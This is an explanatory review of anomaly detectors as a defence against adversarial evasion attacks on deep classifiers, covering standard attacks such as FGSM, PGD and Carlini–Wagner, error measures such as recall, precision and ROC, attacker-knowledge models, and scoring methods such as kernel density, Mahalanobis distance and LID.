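# Anomaly detection as a defence against adversarial inputs to deep classifiers, and the trade-off between recall and precision

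## Evasion attacks, anomaly detectors and how their errors are counted

Anomaly detection is one of several defences against attacks on machine-learning classifiers. A detector, which is a second model or test, checks each input and holds back those that look unlike ordinary data, so that nobody acts on the classifier's answer to them. The defence assumes that tampered inputs differ detectably from ordinary data even when they look normal to a person. Researchers have tried it on handwritten digits, photographs and readings from medical sensors, and the results vary widely with the attack and with what the attacker knows.

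Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019), in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, define a classifier as a function that takes a list of numbers and returns one of K categories. For MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, the numbers are pixel brightnesses and the categories are the digits 0 to 9. A deep classifier computes this function with a neural network of many layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds the results and applies a simple non-linear rule, and the last layer produces one score per category. The softmax then converts these scores into numbers between zero and one that sum to one, which users read as probabilities. The category with the highest probability becomes the label. Training sets the weights by lowering a loss, a number that grows as the network's outputs on labelled examples get worse. The trained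 classifier divides the input space into regions, one per category, whose borders are its decision boundaries.

### Evasion attacks

An evasion attack changes an input at the time of use, pushing it across a decision boundary so that a trained classifier gives a wrong output. It leaves the classifier unchanged, whereas a poisoning attack tampers with the training data. An input that an evasion attack has changed is an adversarial input, which much of the literature calls an "adversarial example". A clean input is one that no attacker has changed, even if it is unusual, such as the heart-rate trace of a patient in crisis.

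The usual example of an adversarial input is an altered photograph of a panda. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, added a faint computed pattern to the photograph and changed the label that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, gave it. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) reprints the example, in which the label went from "panda" at 57.7% confidence to "gibbon" at 99.3%. No pixel value changed by more than 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record.

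Evasion attacks are older than deep learning. Biggio and Roli, in *Wild Patterns*, trace them to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen word changes could get a spam email past a simple filter while keeping it readable. Deep networks are still vulnerable, and *GraphRectify* (2026), a paper on detectors, takes this as its starting point.

Attackers outside the laboratory tend to use simpler methods. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, reports that the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020, by people who wore masks or submitted deepfakes or pictures of somebody else. It also describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, in which researchers found 100 adversarial samples among 4,600 that the system had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than computing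 changes to them. Academic work on detectors concentrates on computed changes, so its error rates may not apply to this kind of fraud.

Why should a change that nobody can see matter so much? Goodfellow and colleagues answer with a piece of arithmetic. Take a model that multiplies an input x by a list of weights w and adds up the products. If the attacker adds a small change η to the input, the sum becomes

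$$w^\top (x+\eta) = w^\top x + w^\top \eta .$$

An attacker can raise each pixel by ε where its weight is positive and lower it by ε where its weight is negative. Every change then increases the weighted sum, which grows by εmn, where n is the number of pixels and m is the average size of a weight. With ε = 0.01 and m = 0.1, the sum grows by 1 for an image of 1,000 pixels and by 100 for an image of 100,000. The effect on the output grows with the size of the image, even though the change to each pixel stays tiny. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesise that they behave linearly enough for the same attack to work. The attack does work easily on them, which supports the hypothesis.

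Measuring the size of a change to an image requires a distance. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the three in common use. L0 is the number of pixels that differ. L2 is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. L∞ is the largest difference at any single pixel. If an attacker shifts all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 0.1, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, the L0 distance is 784, the L2 distance is 2.8 and the L∞ distance is 0.1. Turning one black pixel white instead gives a distance of 1 on all three measures, so this change is smaller than the first by L0 and L2 but ten times as large by L∞.

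The perturbation budget is the largest change an attacker may make, measured by a stated distance. An L∞ budget of 0.1 allows the faint shift of the whole image but not the single white pixel. A budget therefore means little unless the distance is known. Carlini and Wagner note that none of the three distances matches human perception perfectly.

Three attacks recur in the literature on detectors. All three use the gradient of the loss, which measures whether a small increase in each pixel's value raises or lowers the loss, and how fast.

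The fast gradient sign method, from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes one step. It moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big),$$

where θ stands for the network's weights and y for the correct label. Crude as this is, with ε = 0.25 it drove a simple MNIST classifier to an error rate of 99.9%.

Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps of the same kind and, after each one, moves the input back inside the budget if it has left it. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and reached nearly the same loss every time. They conjecture from this that no other attack that uses only gradients will do much better.

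The Carlini–Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that suffices. It fixes the wrong label that the attacker wants and minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\cdot \ell(x+\delta),$$

where δ is the change and ℓ is a penalty that falls as the wanted label pulls ahead of its rivals. The attack searches for a suitable c: too small a value leaves the label unchanged, and too large a value yields a bigger change than necessary. Carlini and Wagner report one case in which altering only the last binary digit of each pixel was enough to fool a large image classifier. Small changes plausibly leave a detector less to find, and Miller and colleagues note in their survey that detectors do find this attack harder to catch than earlier ones.

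### The detector and its score

*ROAST* (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical system in which a sensor sends a diabetic patient's glucose readings through a phone to a server, where a detector checks each one. If the detector accepts a reading, a neural network predicts the patient's future glucose, and an app uses the prediction to suggest a dose of insulin. If the detector flags a reading, the patient may look at it and the sensor may take it again. Without the detector, an attacker who can alter readings on their way to the phone could cause a dangerous dose.

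The detector sits "in front of" the classifier in the sense that the system releases a label only after the detector has accepted the input. Many detectors use the activations of the classifier's layers, so the classifier has to run before they do.

The detector computes an anomaly score, which rises as an input looks less like clean data. It flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold set by the defender, and accepts it otherwise. The score can be very simple. Miller and colleagues consider an attack that turns a limited number of dark pixels in an MNIST image white. A clean digit usually forms one connected white region, and the attack nearly always leaves separate white specks beside it. The number of white regions can therefore serve as the anomaly score, and a threshold of one flags any image with two or more. This works well against that attack, but it would not obviously help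 against one that spreads a faint change over the whole image.

### Counting the errors

A detector can miss an attack or raise a false alarm, and the two errors have different consequences. Elnawawy and colleagues point out that in a hospital, a missed attack lets a wrong prediction reach the people treating the patient. False alarms can slow their response to later alerts that require action.

Every common measure of these errors can be calculated from one table of counts. Suppose a detector flags 900 of 1,000 adversarial inputs and 50 of 1,000 clean ones.

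| | Adversarial inputs | Clean inputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 50 | 950 |
| Accepted | 100 | 950 | 1,050 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

Recall, which many papers call the true-positive rate, is the share of adversarial inputs that the detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of clean inputs that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are adversarial. A detector that flags 900 of 1,000 adversarial inputs and 50 of 1,000 clean inputs has a recall of 90%, a false-positive rate of 5% and a precision of 94.7% (900 of 950).

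Recall and the false-positive rate are each calculated from a single column, so they would stay the same if the test had ten times as many clean inputs. Attacks make up half of the inputs here, and precision falls when that share is smaller because it depends on both columns.

The table describes one threshold. If the defender lowers it, the detector flags more inputs, both adversarial and clean, so recall and the false-positive rate each rise or stay the same. The ROC curve plots recall against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold. It runs from the corner where the detector flags nothing to the corner where it flags everything. The detector in the table is at the point with a 5% false-positive rate and 90% recall.

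The area under the curve (AUC) summarises the curve in one number. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen adversarial input has a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5. Counting white regions achieves 0.97 against the attack that leaves specks. But the AUC includes thresholds that nobody would use, such as those that flag half of all clean inputs. Two detectors with the same AUC can perform very differently at a false-positive rate of 1%, which is closer to where a working system would have to run.

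These rates also depend as much on the attack and the kind of data as on the detector. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, rebuilt two detectors trained on examples of attacks, and ran the Carlini–Wagner attack against the classifiers they protected. On MNIST, the detectors caught 98% or more of the adversarial inputs. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, they reached 70% recall only with a false-positive rate of 40%. Such a detector would flag 400 of every 1,000 clean photographs, and its precision would be only 64% even if half of all inputs were attacks. Carlini and Wagner reasonably count this as a failure.

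### What the attacker knows

The attack in that test targeted only the classifier. Carlini and Wagner treat this as the easiest of three cases, in which a "zero-knowledge" attacker is unaware that a detector exists. A "perfect-knowledge" attacker has the detector's parameters and searches for an input that fools both classifier and detector, typically by combining the two into one loss and running the usual attack on it. A "limited-knowledge" attacker knows the type of detector and how it was trained, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data. This attacker trains a substitute on similar data, attacks it, and hopes the result also fools the original.

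An oblivious attacker knows nothing about the detector or ignores it. An adaptive attacker has partial or full knowledge of the detector and uses that knowledge to try to fool both the detector and the classifier.

Papers use "zero-knowledge" and "white-box" in different senses. Carlini and Wagner's zero-knowledge attacker has no knowledge of the detector but may know every weight in the classifier. Biggio and Roli use the same term for an attacker who knows little about the classifier and has to learn by querying it. NIST defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, and includes adaptive attacks in that category. Elnawawy and colleagues call their attacks white-box because the attacks use the classifier's gradients, but they assume an attacker who is unaware of the detector and does not try to lower its anomaly score. That attacker is oblivious by the definitions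 above, so recall figures from such tests do not directly measure recall against an adaptive attacker.

Researchers disagree about which attacker a fair test should assume. NIST wants every defence to be tested against strong adaptive attacks, and *GraphRectify* includes them in its final evaluation because they have often evaded detectors that had looked reliable. Miller and colleagues think it is less realistic to assume that an attacker has full knowledge of the detector than of the classifier. Anyone who can send inputs to a classifier and read its labels can gradually build a copy of it. An attacker may have no way to query the detector like this, and in a security-sensitive setting would probably have to get its details from an insider, against whom organisations have other protections. A defender could also choose at random among several detectors for each input, so that even an insider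 would not know which one would be used.

This is a fair point about how likely each attacker is, but a weaker reason to skip the harder test, because a defence that relies on secrecy stops working once attackers learn the secret. The oblivious test is still useful as a minimum, since Carlini and Wagner observe that a detector which fails against an attacker unaware of it will also fail against better-informed ones.

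### Why reject an input instead of classifying it correctly

The main alternative to detection is robust classification, which aims to give an adversarial input its correct label. The best-known method is adversarial training, in which the defender adds correctly labelled adversarial inputs to the training data. A defender might still prefer detection, first because it leaves the classifier unchanged, so every input that the detector accepts gets the same label as before. Adversarial training usually reduces accuracy on clean inputs. Miller and colleagues found that an adversarially trained network lost roughly 10% in accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images compared with the ordinary version. However, a detector also rejects some clean inputs. At a false-positive rate of 5%, one clean input in twenty gets no label.

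The second reason is that a correct label has value only when an honest party supplied the input and an honest party receives the result. Miller, Wang and Kesidis (2017), in *When Not to Classify*, describe two ways an adversarial input can reach a classifier. An attacker may intercept an honest person's input and alter it, or may take an image from a private stock, perturb it and submit it. Miller et al. argue that in the second case no honest party is waiting for the answer, so a correct label helps nobody except possibly the attacker. The same is true of interception if the attacker also seizes the answer before it gets back to the sender.

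The argument is convincing when only the attacker receives the label, but weaker when the attacker supplies the input and someone else receives the label. For example, when an attacker emails a malicious program, the mail server receives the verdict, and its owner wants the correct one, "malicious". Even so, flagging the program as anomalous would serve the owner about as well, since either result leads to blocking it. The 2019 survey acknowledges that the analysis does not cover physical attacks, such as stickers on a road sign. In that case, a car receives the label and needs to know what the sign says.

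For such cases, Miller, Wang and Kesidis argue separately that an alarm allows a cautious response. The car can slow down, pull over and wait for instructions. A clinic can repeat a scan instead of diagnosing from a doctored one, and a door can stay locked. This depends on having a safe fallback that can be used without too much disruption. If cars pull over whenever they detect a suspicious sign, an attacker can stop traffic by putting stickers on signs.

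A system that answers "don't know" whenever it flags an input also lets an attacker who sees the answers map the detector. Miller and colleagues raise this in a footnote to their survey and advise against returning such an answer wherever the attacker might receive it. A correct label is most clearly useless when the attacker is the only recipient, but that is also when an open refusal reveals most to the attacker. In that case, the defender would have to log the alarm without revealing it and return some label anyway.

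### The argument for the defence

None of these reasons carries weight unless the detector can tell adversarial inputs from clean ones. Elnawawy and colleagues state the underlying assumption outright: adversarial inputs are anomalous with respect to the distribution of clean data. Miller and colleagues put forward a close relative of it as a hypothesis, that a change too small for people to see may still be detectable by machine. A working defence needs more than that. Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

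1. Adversarial inputs are anomalous: they differ systematically from clean inputs, including clean inputs that are rare or extreme.
2. A detector can compute a score that measures this difference.
3. Some threshold on that score gives both acceptable recall and acceptable precision under the conditions in which the system will run.
4. An attacker cannot make an input that the classifier gets wrong and that also looks ordinary to the detector.

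If all four premises hold, a defender can put a detector in front of an existing classifier and stop most evasion attacks with a tolerable number of false alarms. The premises can fail separately. Adversarial inputs might differ from clean ones in a way that no practical score detects. A score might separate the two on average, but with so much overlap that every threshold either misses too many attacks or flags too many clean inputs. Good results on the first three premises would not establish the fourth, since the adversarial inputs in a test set may look anomalous only because the attack that produced them was not designed to make them look ordinary.

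## Whether an adversarial input is an anomaly

The defence first assumes that adversarial inputs differ systematically from clean ones. Whether an input is adversarial depends on how it was made, but a detector has only the input itself, so it has to infer an attack from how unusual the input is compared with other data. This inference fails whenever a clean input is unusual or an adversarial one is ordinary.

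### Attacked, foreign, rare and misclassified inputs

Clean inputs can look suspicious for several reasons. Some come from another distribution, a source the classifier was never meant to handle, such as a photograph of a house number sent to a classifier of animals and vehicles. Others come from the right source but have rare values, such as a very high glucose reading after a large meal. A classifier also gets some ordinary inputs wrong. The CIFAR-10 classifier that Miller and colleagues set out to protect is 89.5% accurate, so it mislabels about 1,050 of the 10,000 test photographs even without an attack.

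Flagging any of these inputs counts as a false alarm, even when the operator would want to know about them. Misclassified images are especially likely to be flagged. When Miller and colleagues set their detector to a false-positive rate of 8.5%, it flagged 15.9% of the clean images that the classifier had got wrong. It accepted the other 84%, so it is a poor detector of ordinary classification errors.

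Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues (*Learning from the Good Ones*, 2025) classify blood-glucose readings separately by whether they were attacked and whether they are unusual. They count a reading as high if it exceeds 125 mg/dL in a fasting patient, or 180 mg/dL two hours after a meal. The table illustrates their four combinations with invented readings from a fasting patient.

| | Normal reading | Abnormal reading |
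|---|---|---|
| Clean | True level of 100, reported as 100 | True level of 250, reported as 250 |
| Attacked | True level of 55, reported as 100 | True level of 100, reported as 250 |

Both abnormal readings are 250, so a score computed from that number alone cannot separate the attacked one from the clean one. The same is true of the two readings of 100. A detector can do better by using context, such as the patient's heart rate or the previous hour's readings, which could show a suspicious jump from 100 to 250 in five minutes.

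The attack in this study always pushes readings into the high range, so its results don't cover attacked readings that look normal. Even among these high readings, the detector misses more attacks on patients whose clean records contain many abnormal readings.

Clean data contain plenty of outliers. In their 2026 paper, Elnawawy and colleagues applied two standard statistical rules to clean records from the same glucose dataset. A rule based on distance from the median marked 11.9% of an average patient's data as outliers, and a rule based on the spread of the middle half of the data marked 3.2%. The authors warn that such values may be genuine and medically important. A detector that flagged every outlier would therefore raise false alarms on clean data at these rates.

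An experiment's design can also guarantee that the adversarial inputs are anomalous. For one hospital dataset, the same researchers restricted the attacker to pacemaker rates of 150 to 200 beats per minute to keep the attack clinically plausible, but the highest rate recorded in the data was 130. A rule that flagged every rate above 130 would catch all of these attacks with no false alarms on the recorded data, so good results there are weak evidence that attacks in general are anomalous.

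### The case for the premise

The main argument that adversarial inputs are anomalies is that programs can measure much that people overlook. *Detecting Adversarial Examples* (2018) compares detecting these inputs to steganalysis, the detection of messages hidden in image files. A hidden message can change the statistics of an image's pixels while leaving the image looking the same, and steganalysts have long experience in finding such changes.

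Miller and colleagues give a more specific reason for their hypothesis that changes invisible to people are "machine-detectable". Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a cat until the classifier labels it "dog". The change is small, so the network's internal activations should still resemble those for a cat. They should also be unusual for a dog, since the image does not show one. They therefore expect an adversarial input to be "too atypical" of the class the classifier assigns it and "too typical" of its original class.

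Their results support this for the attacks they tried. Versions of their detector reached an AUC of 0.99 against the fast gradient sign method on MNIST and 0.93 on CIFAR-10. Against the Carlini–Wagner attack on CIFAR-10, the AUC was 0.91, with 81% recall at a false-positive rate of 12%.

*The Odds are Odd* (2019), which proposes its own detector, summarises two bolder claims from 2017: that adversarial inputs come from a different distribution than natural data, and that they lie in regions where the model has low confidence. Carlini and Wagner confirmed that one early detector, which uses the inner layers of a CIFAR-10 classifier, caught 99% of the inputs from simple attacks such as the fast gradient sign method. Against their own attack, the best version they could train caught 81%, with a false-positive rate of 28%.

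A high score might also mean only that the detector responds to any kind of disturbance. Miller and colleagues tested this on MNIST, where clean digits are almost pure black and white, so any grey haze stands out. They added random noise to the clean digits, with the same mean and variance as the changes made by the fast gradient sign method, and retrained the classifier and the detector on the noisy digits. The AUC of a detector that examined one layer of the network fell from 0.99 to 0.87, while a version that examined two layers reached 0.96. Some of the original success therefore came from the lack of noise in MNIST images, but much of it remained when noise was added.

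### Three signals that Carlini and Wagner checked

Carlini and Wagner retested several properties that other researchers had proposed as signs of adversarial inputs, using a stronger attack and more than one dataset.

One of these properties concerned principal components. Principal component analysis describes each image as a mixture of fixed patterns, ordered from those along which the dataset's images vary most to those along which they vary least. Hendrycks and Gimpel had found that adversarial images put unusual weight on the last patterns. Carlini and Wagner reproduced this on MNIST and traced it to the pixels along the border, which are nearly always zero because the digits sit in the middle of the image. The last 74 of the 784 patterns consist almost entirely of these border pixels and together account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance. An attack that spreads small changes over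 the whole image makes the border slightly grey, which puts unusual weight on the last patterns.

The difference on MNIST was real, but it came from the border around the digits. Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference on CIFAR-10, whose photographs have no such border. They point out that an attacker could probably avoid detection on MNIST by leaving the border unchanged.

Feinman and colleagues proposed that adversarial inputs lie where clean data are sparse. Their detector uses the activations of the network's last hidden layer to estimate how densely training images of the assigned class cluster around an input, and it flags the input if the density is low. This worked on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner compared each test image with its closest adversarial version and found that the adversarial version had the higher density 80% of the time. For those pairs, any threshold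 low enough to accept the original image also accepts the adversarial one.

Miller and colleagues attribute this failure to the particular density estimate rather than to density estimation in general. Their detector also models the density of activations, but it uses several layers and a distribution better suited to non-negative activations, and it compares the assigned class with the likely original class. Its AUC of 0.91 against the same attack supports their view. The 80% finding shows that adversarial inputs do not always fall in sparse regions, but a better measure of what is unusual might still detect them.

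Even without an attacker, a high likelihood under a generative model is poor evidence that an image is of the kind the model was trained on. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) reports that a model trained on CIFAR-10 can give higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. Such models seem to capture low-level pixel statistics more than the content of the picture.

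Such results are less strange given how probability density behaves in high dimensions. If 1,000 independent numbers are each drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the density is highest where all of them are zero. Yet a list of 1,000 zeros would look nothing like a real sample, because nearly every sample lies about 32 units from that point. The 2018 paper leaves open whether the fault lies with the models or with high-dimensional likelihoods as such, and it notes that other measures and modified training had already enabled generative models to recognise foreign data. It does not test adversarial inputs, but it is relevant here because it shows that an input can be unlike clean data without being improbable under a model of clean data.

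The last of the three checks was a two-sample test of whether two sets of images come from the same distribution. The test measures a distance between the sets, then pools the images, repeatedly splits them at random, and measures the distance for each split. If the real split gives a distance no larger than a typical random split, the test has found no evidence of a difference. This should be easier than detection, because one set is known to be clean and the other is either all clean or all adversarial, whereas a detector has to classify each input alone. But the test failed to separate clean from adversarial images on MNIST with sets of 100, and on CIFAR-10 with sets of 10,000, the entire test set.

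Carlini and Wagner concluded that statistical tests would not detect adversarial inputs without significant modification. The distributions of clean and adversarial inputs do differ, however. The layer-reading detector in the same study caught 81% of attacks while flagging 28% of clean images, which would be impossible if the distributions were the same. The two-sample test was too weak to find the difference, at least in the approximate form that is practical to compute.

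Their wider conclusion, that there were "no known intrinsic properties" separating adversarial images from regular ones, is more careful. Several properties separated the two in a particular dataset or under a particular attack, but none did so for every dataset and attack.

### The signature of an attack

A property can hold for one attack and not another because each algorithm searches for adversarial inputs in its own way and tends to stop in a characteristic place. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues explain this for two standard attacks in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). Projected gradient descent keeps raising the loss for as long as it runs, so it ends with inputs on which the classifier is abnormally confident in the wrong label. The Carlini–Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, so its inputs lie just across the decision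 boundary, and a little random noise often pushes them back.

The detector in *The Odds are Odd* detects both traits by comparing the classifier's scores on an input with its scores on noisy copies. It detected the standard attacks well, but Tramèr and colleagues call it a common misconception that such peculiarities can reveal *all* adversarial inputs. An adversarial input does not, by definition, have to produce extreme confidence or lie close to a boundary. The Carlini–Wagner attack has a setting for how far the wrong label's score must exceed the others. Raising it produces inputs further from the boundary but requires a larger change to the original. An attacker can also aim for the same confidence and resistance to noise as an average clean image.

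The signatures of different attacks can be very distinct. In *Identification of Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples*, Souri, Khorramshahi and colleagues (2021) attacked CIFAR-10 images with five algorithms and trained a network to classify each image by the algorithm used, or as clean. The network was right 94.2% of the time when given both the attacked image and the exact change, but only 57.5% of the time when given the image alone, which is all a real detector would have. With the image alone, it recognised just 12% of clean images, which is worse than guessing among the six classes.

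Souri and colleagues then trained another network to reconstruct the clean image, and subtracted the result from the input to estimate the change. With this estimate, accuracy returned to 94.2%, and the system recognised every clean image. This is good evidence that small changes leave recoverable traces. But the system had seen all five algorithms during training and succeeded by learning what each one does, so the experiment does not show that it could recognise traces of a sixth.

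### Features that predict the label

The evidence so far concerns where adversarial inputs end up, while other research examines what the changes consist of. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that attacks exploit patterns that people cannot see but that do predict the label. On this account, the changes look much less anomalous.

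A feature, in their terms, is any number one can compute from an image. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature f is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label y. It is useful but non-robust if an attacker can reverse this relation with an allowed change δ:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big] > 0 \quad\text{but}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] < 0 .$$

To test whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues picked a random new class for each CIFAR-10 training image, changed the image slightly until a standard classifier gave it that class, and relabelled it to match. To a person, the resulting photographs look mislabelled, such as a cat marked "ship" or a truck marked "frog". A new network trained only on these images still classified 63.3% of unaltered test photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% for training on the original data and 10% for guessing.

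When the new labels are random, the changes might have added a trace of the new class's visible features. Goh, in a published reply, found that such leakage could account for a small part of the accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues had also run a version in which every class always received the same wrong label, so that learning from the visible content would consistently lead to the wrong answer. The network trained on those images still reached 43.7% accuracy. Useful non-robust features therefore exist, and attacks can add them to images.

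This would help explain why adversarial images can sit in dense regions. If an attack on a cat photograph adds patterns typical of dogs, the layers that detect those patterns may respond as they would to an ordinary dog. The image is still unusual because clean photographs rarely combine a cat's outline with a dog's fine texture. The features account therefore weakens the idea that the change itself looks foreign, but it fits well with Miller and colleagues' expectation that an attacked input resembles two classes at once.

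Later papers dispute how far the account holds. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) presents evidence that many non-robust features are entangled with robust ones, responding to small patterns that accompany the visible ones. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are fully useful, because if they were, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. Nakkiran raised the objection that matters most for detection by constructing adversarial inputs that do not exploit predictive features at all. Ilyas and colleagues accept this result and say that their finding does not rule out other causes.

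Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, tried to measure how common each type is. For every network they attacked, they trained four more with the same design and data but different random starting weights. A change that also shifts the outputs of the other four has probably altered a feature that all of them learned from the data. If it affects only the attacked network, they call the input a "bug", meaning a flaw specific to that network's weights. On CIFAR-10, about 40% of successful adversarial inputs hardly affected the other networks at an L∞ budget of 3/255, compared with only 0.2% at 8/255, a common budget in the literature.

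Bugs also behave oddly. Crawford and colleagues deliberately generated bugs and applied the small crops, rotations and colour shifts used in training. About 86% returned to their original label, whereas inputs from an ordinary attack kept the wrong label 95% of the time. The loss around a bug rises steeply in every direction they plotted, but around an input that uses predictive features it curves about as gently as around a natural photograph.

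A detector that tests how easily a label changes should therefore catch bugs but struggle with inputs that exploit features. This favours attackers who can make larger changes, but those changes can be easier for other detectors to find. When Miller and colleagues tested the Carlini–Wagner attack on CIFAR-10, their detector had an AUC of only 0.71 at the weakest setting, where 31% of attempts fooled the classifier, and detection tended to improve as the attack grew stronger. The two studies used different attacks, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that an attacker who avoids one kind of anomaly by making a larger change may create another.

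## How detectors compute an anomaly score

A detector usually computes an anomaly score by measuring how much each new input differs from a model of clean data. That model can describe the classifier's internal activations, the stability of the classifier's output, or the input itself, and the choice affects which clean inputs the detector wrongly flags.

Crecchi, Melis and colleagues (2022) point out in *FADER* that many detectors share a layout. The defender picks one or more layers of the trained classifier and attaches a small scoring model to each. A combiner merges the scores into one, and the system can output "reject" as well as its usual categories.

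### Density and distance in the classifier's features

A layer's activations form a list of numbers, usually called features. In the later layers, the features of images from the same class tend to cluster together, so a detector can measure how well a new input's features fit the cluster for the class the classifier assigned to it.

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, do this with kernel density estimation. They store the last hidden layer's features for every training image and compute

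$$\hat K(x)=\sum_{x_i\in X_t}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(x_i)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

where φ(x) stands for the features of the input, X_t for the training images of the assigned class t, and σ for a width that the defender chooses. A training image with identical features adds 1 to the sum, one at distance σ adds 0.37, and one at distance 3σ adds almost nothing. The sum is therefore a soft count of close neighbours, and its negative logarithm serves as the anomaly score.

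If the width σ is too small, the density drops to nearly zero between training images, and an ordinary input that falls in a gap gets a high score. If σ is too large, the estimate smooths over real gaps in the data. Even with a good width, a clean digit in unusual handwriting gets a high score because it has few close neighbours.

Feinman and colleagues tracked the density while attacking MNIST digits with the basic iterative method, which repeats the fast gradient sign step many times. With each step, the density under the original class fell and the density under the wrong class rose, and the two usually crossed near the point where the label changed. The score therefore works only until the attacked input reaches the wrong class's cluster.

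How far short the adversarial image stays seems to depend on the attack. Feinman and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 images with a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack that changes few pixels by large amounts, and 92% of the adversarial images had a lower density than their originals. Carlini and Wagner used the closest adversarial version of each image and usually found a higher density than the original's. The size and shape of the change may explain much of the disagreement.

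#### Mahalanobis distance

Kernel density treats a given distance the same way in every direction. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, use the Mahalanobis distance instead, which allows for features that vary by different amounts. From the clean training data they calculate the mean feature vector μ_c of each class c and one covariance matrix Σ, which records how the features vary around their class means and how they vary together. The anomaly score is the squared distance to the nearest class mean:

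$$M(x)=\min_c\,(f(x)-\mu_c)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu_c).$$

Suppose there are only two features and one class, with mean (0,0), variances of 4 and 0.25, and no correlation. The points (2,0) and (0,2) both lie 2 units from the mean in ordinary distance. Their squared Mahalanobis scores are

$$\frac{2^2}{4}=1\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{2^2}{0.25}=16.$$

The point (2,0) is one standard deviation from the mean and (0,2) is four. A detector with a threshold of 9 would accept (2,0) and flag (0,2).

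Lee and colleagues justify using a single covariance matrix for a deep network's features with a known result. If the features of every class follow a multivariate normal distribution with the same covariance, the class probabilities have exactly the softmax form. This doesn't prove that a softmax classifier's features are distributed that way, since it can also work on features with other distributions. Their stronger evidence is that assigning each test image to the nearest class mean, using a distance computed from the shared covariance, was about as accurate as the softmax itself.

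The detector improves the score by first shifting each input slightly in the direction that lowers the input's distance, and by taking a weighted sum of scores from several layers. Together, these steps raised the AUC from 0.94 to 0.99 in a test that used a CIFAR-10 classifier's features to detect photographs of house numbers.

Because all classes share one covariance, ordinary members of a class whose photographs vary more than average lie further from their mean in these units. A single threshold will therefore produce more false alarms for that class than for a more uniform one.

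#### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Another score ignores how far away the neighbours are and uses only how their distances compare. On a flat sheet of evenly spread points, the number of neighbours within a distance r grows with r², and in a solid block it grows with r³. Local intrinsic dimensionality, or LID, estimates this exponent around one input from the distances r₁ to r_k to its k nearest clean neighbours:

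$$\mathrm{LID}(x)=-\left(\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}.$$

The LID estimate is 1.7 for a point whose four neighbours are at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, and about 26 if they are at 3.7, 3.8, 3.9 and 4.0. The second pattern is typical of a point outside a cluster, because every member of the cluster is about equally far from it. An isolated clean input produces the same pattern, so LID will tend to flag it too.

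Craighero, Angaroni and colleagues (2021), in *Unity is strength*, compared LID with the Mahalanobis score on the same networks and attacks. Against the Carlini–Wagner attack on CIFAR-10, LID had an AUC of 0.81 on one network and 0.82 on another, while the Mahalanobis score reached 0.87 and 0.96. Different scores also caught partly different inputs, and a combination of LID, Mahalanobis and a third score had the best AUC in nearly all 24 settings.

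#### Comparing the features with the classifier's answer

Miller and colleagues turn their expectation that an attacked input looks "too atypical" of its new class and "too typical" of its old one into a single score. They fit a density model to the features of each class. For a new input, the detector takes the class that the classifier chose and, among the others, the class whose density is highest, which is its best guess at the original. It rescales the two densities to sum to one, giving a pair P, and does the same with the classifier's own probabilities for the two classes, giving Q. The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of disagreement between two sets of probabilities:

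$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_c P_c\log\frac{P_c}{Q_c}.$$

An attacker might alter a cat photograph so that the classifier gives dog 0.99 and cat 0.01, while the feature densities give dog 0.3 and cat 0.7. The divergence between the two is then 2.6. For a clean dog photograph with the same classifier output and feature densities of 0.98 for dog and 0.02 for cat, the divergence is 0.004.

A clean image that the classifier gets wrong can show the same disagreement. To reduce such false alarms, Miller and colleagues divide the score by how often the classifier confuses the two classes on clean data. If it labels 5% of clean cat images as dogs, the score for that pair is multiplied by 20, but if it labels only 0.1% of them as trucks, the multiplier is 1,000. Common mistakes are therefore weighted less than rare ones, so a clean image is more likely to be flagged if the classifier gets it wrong in an unusual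 way.

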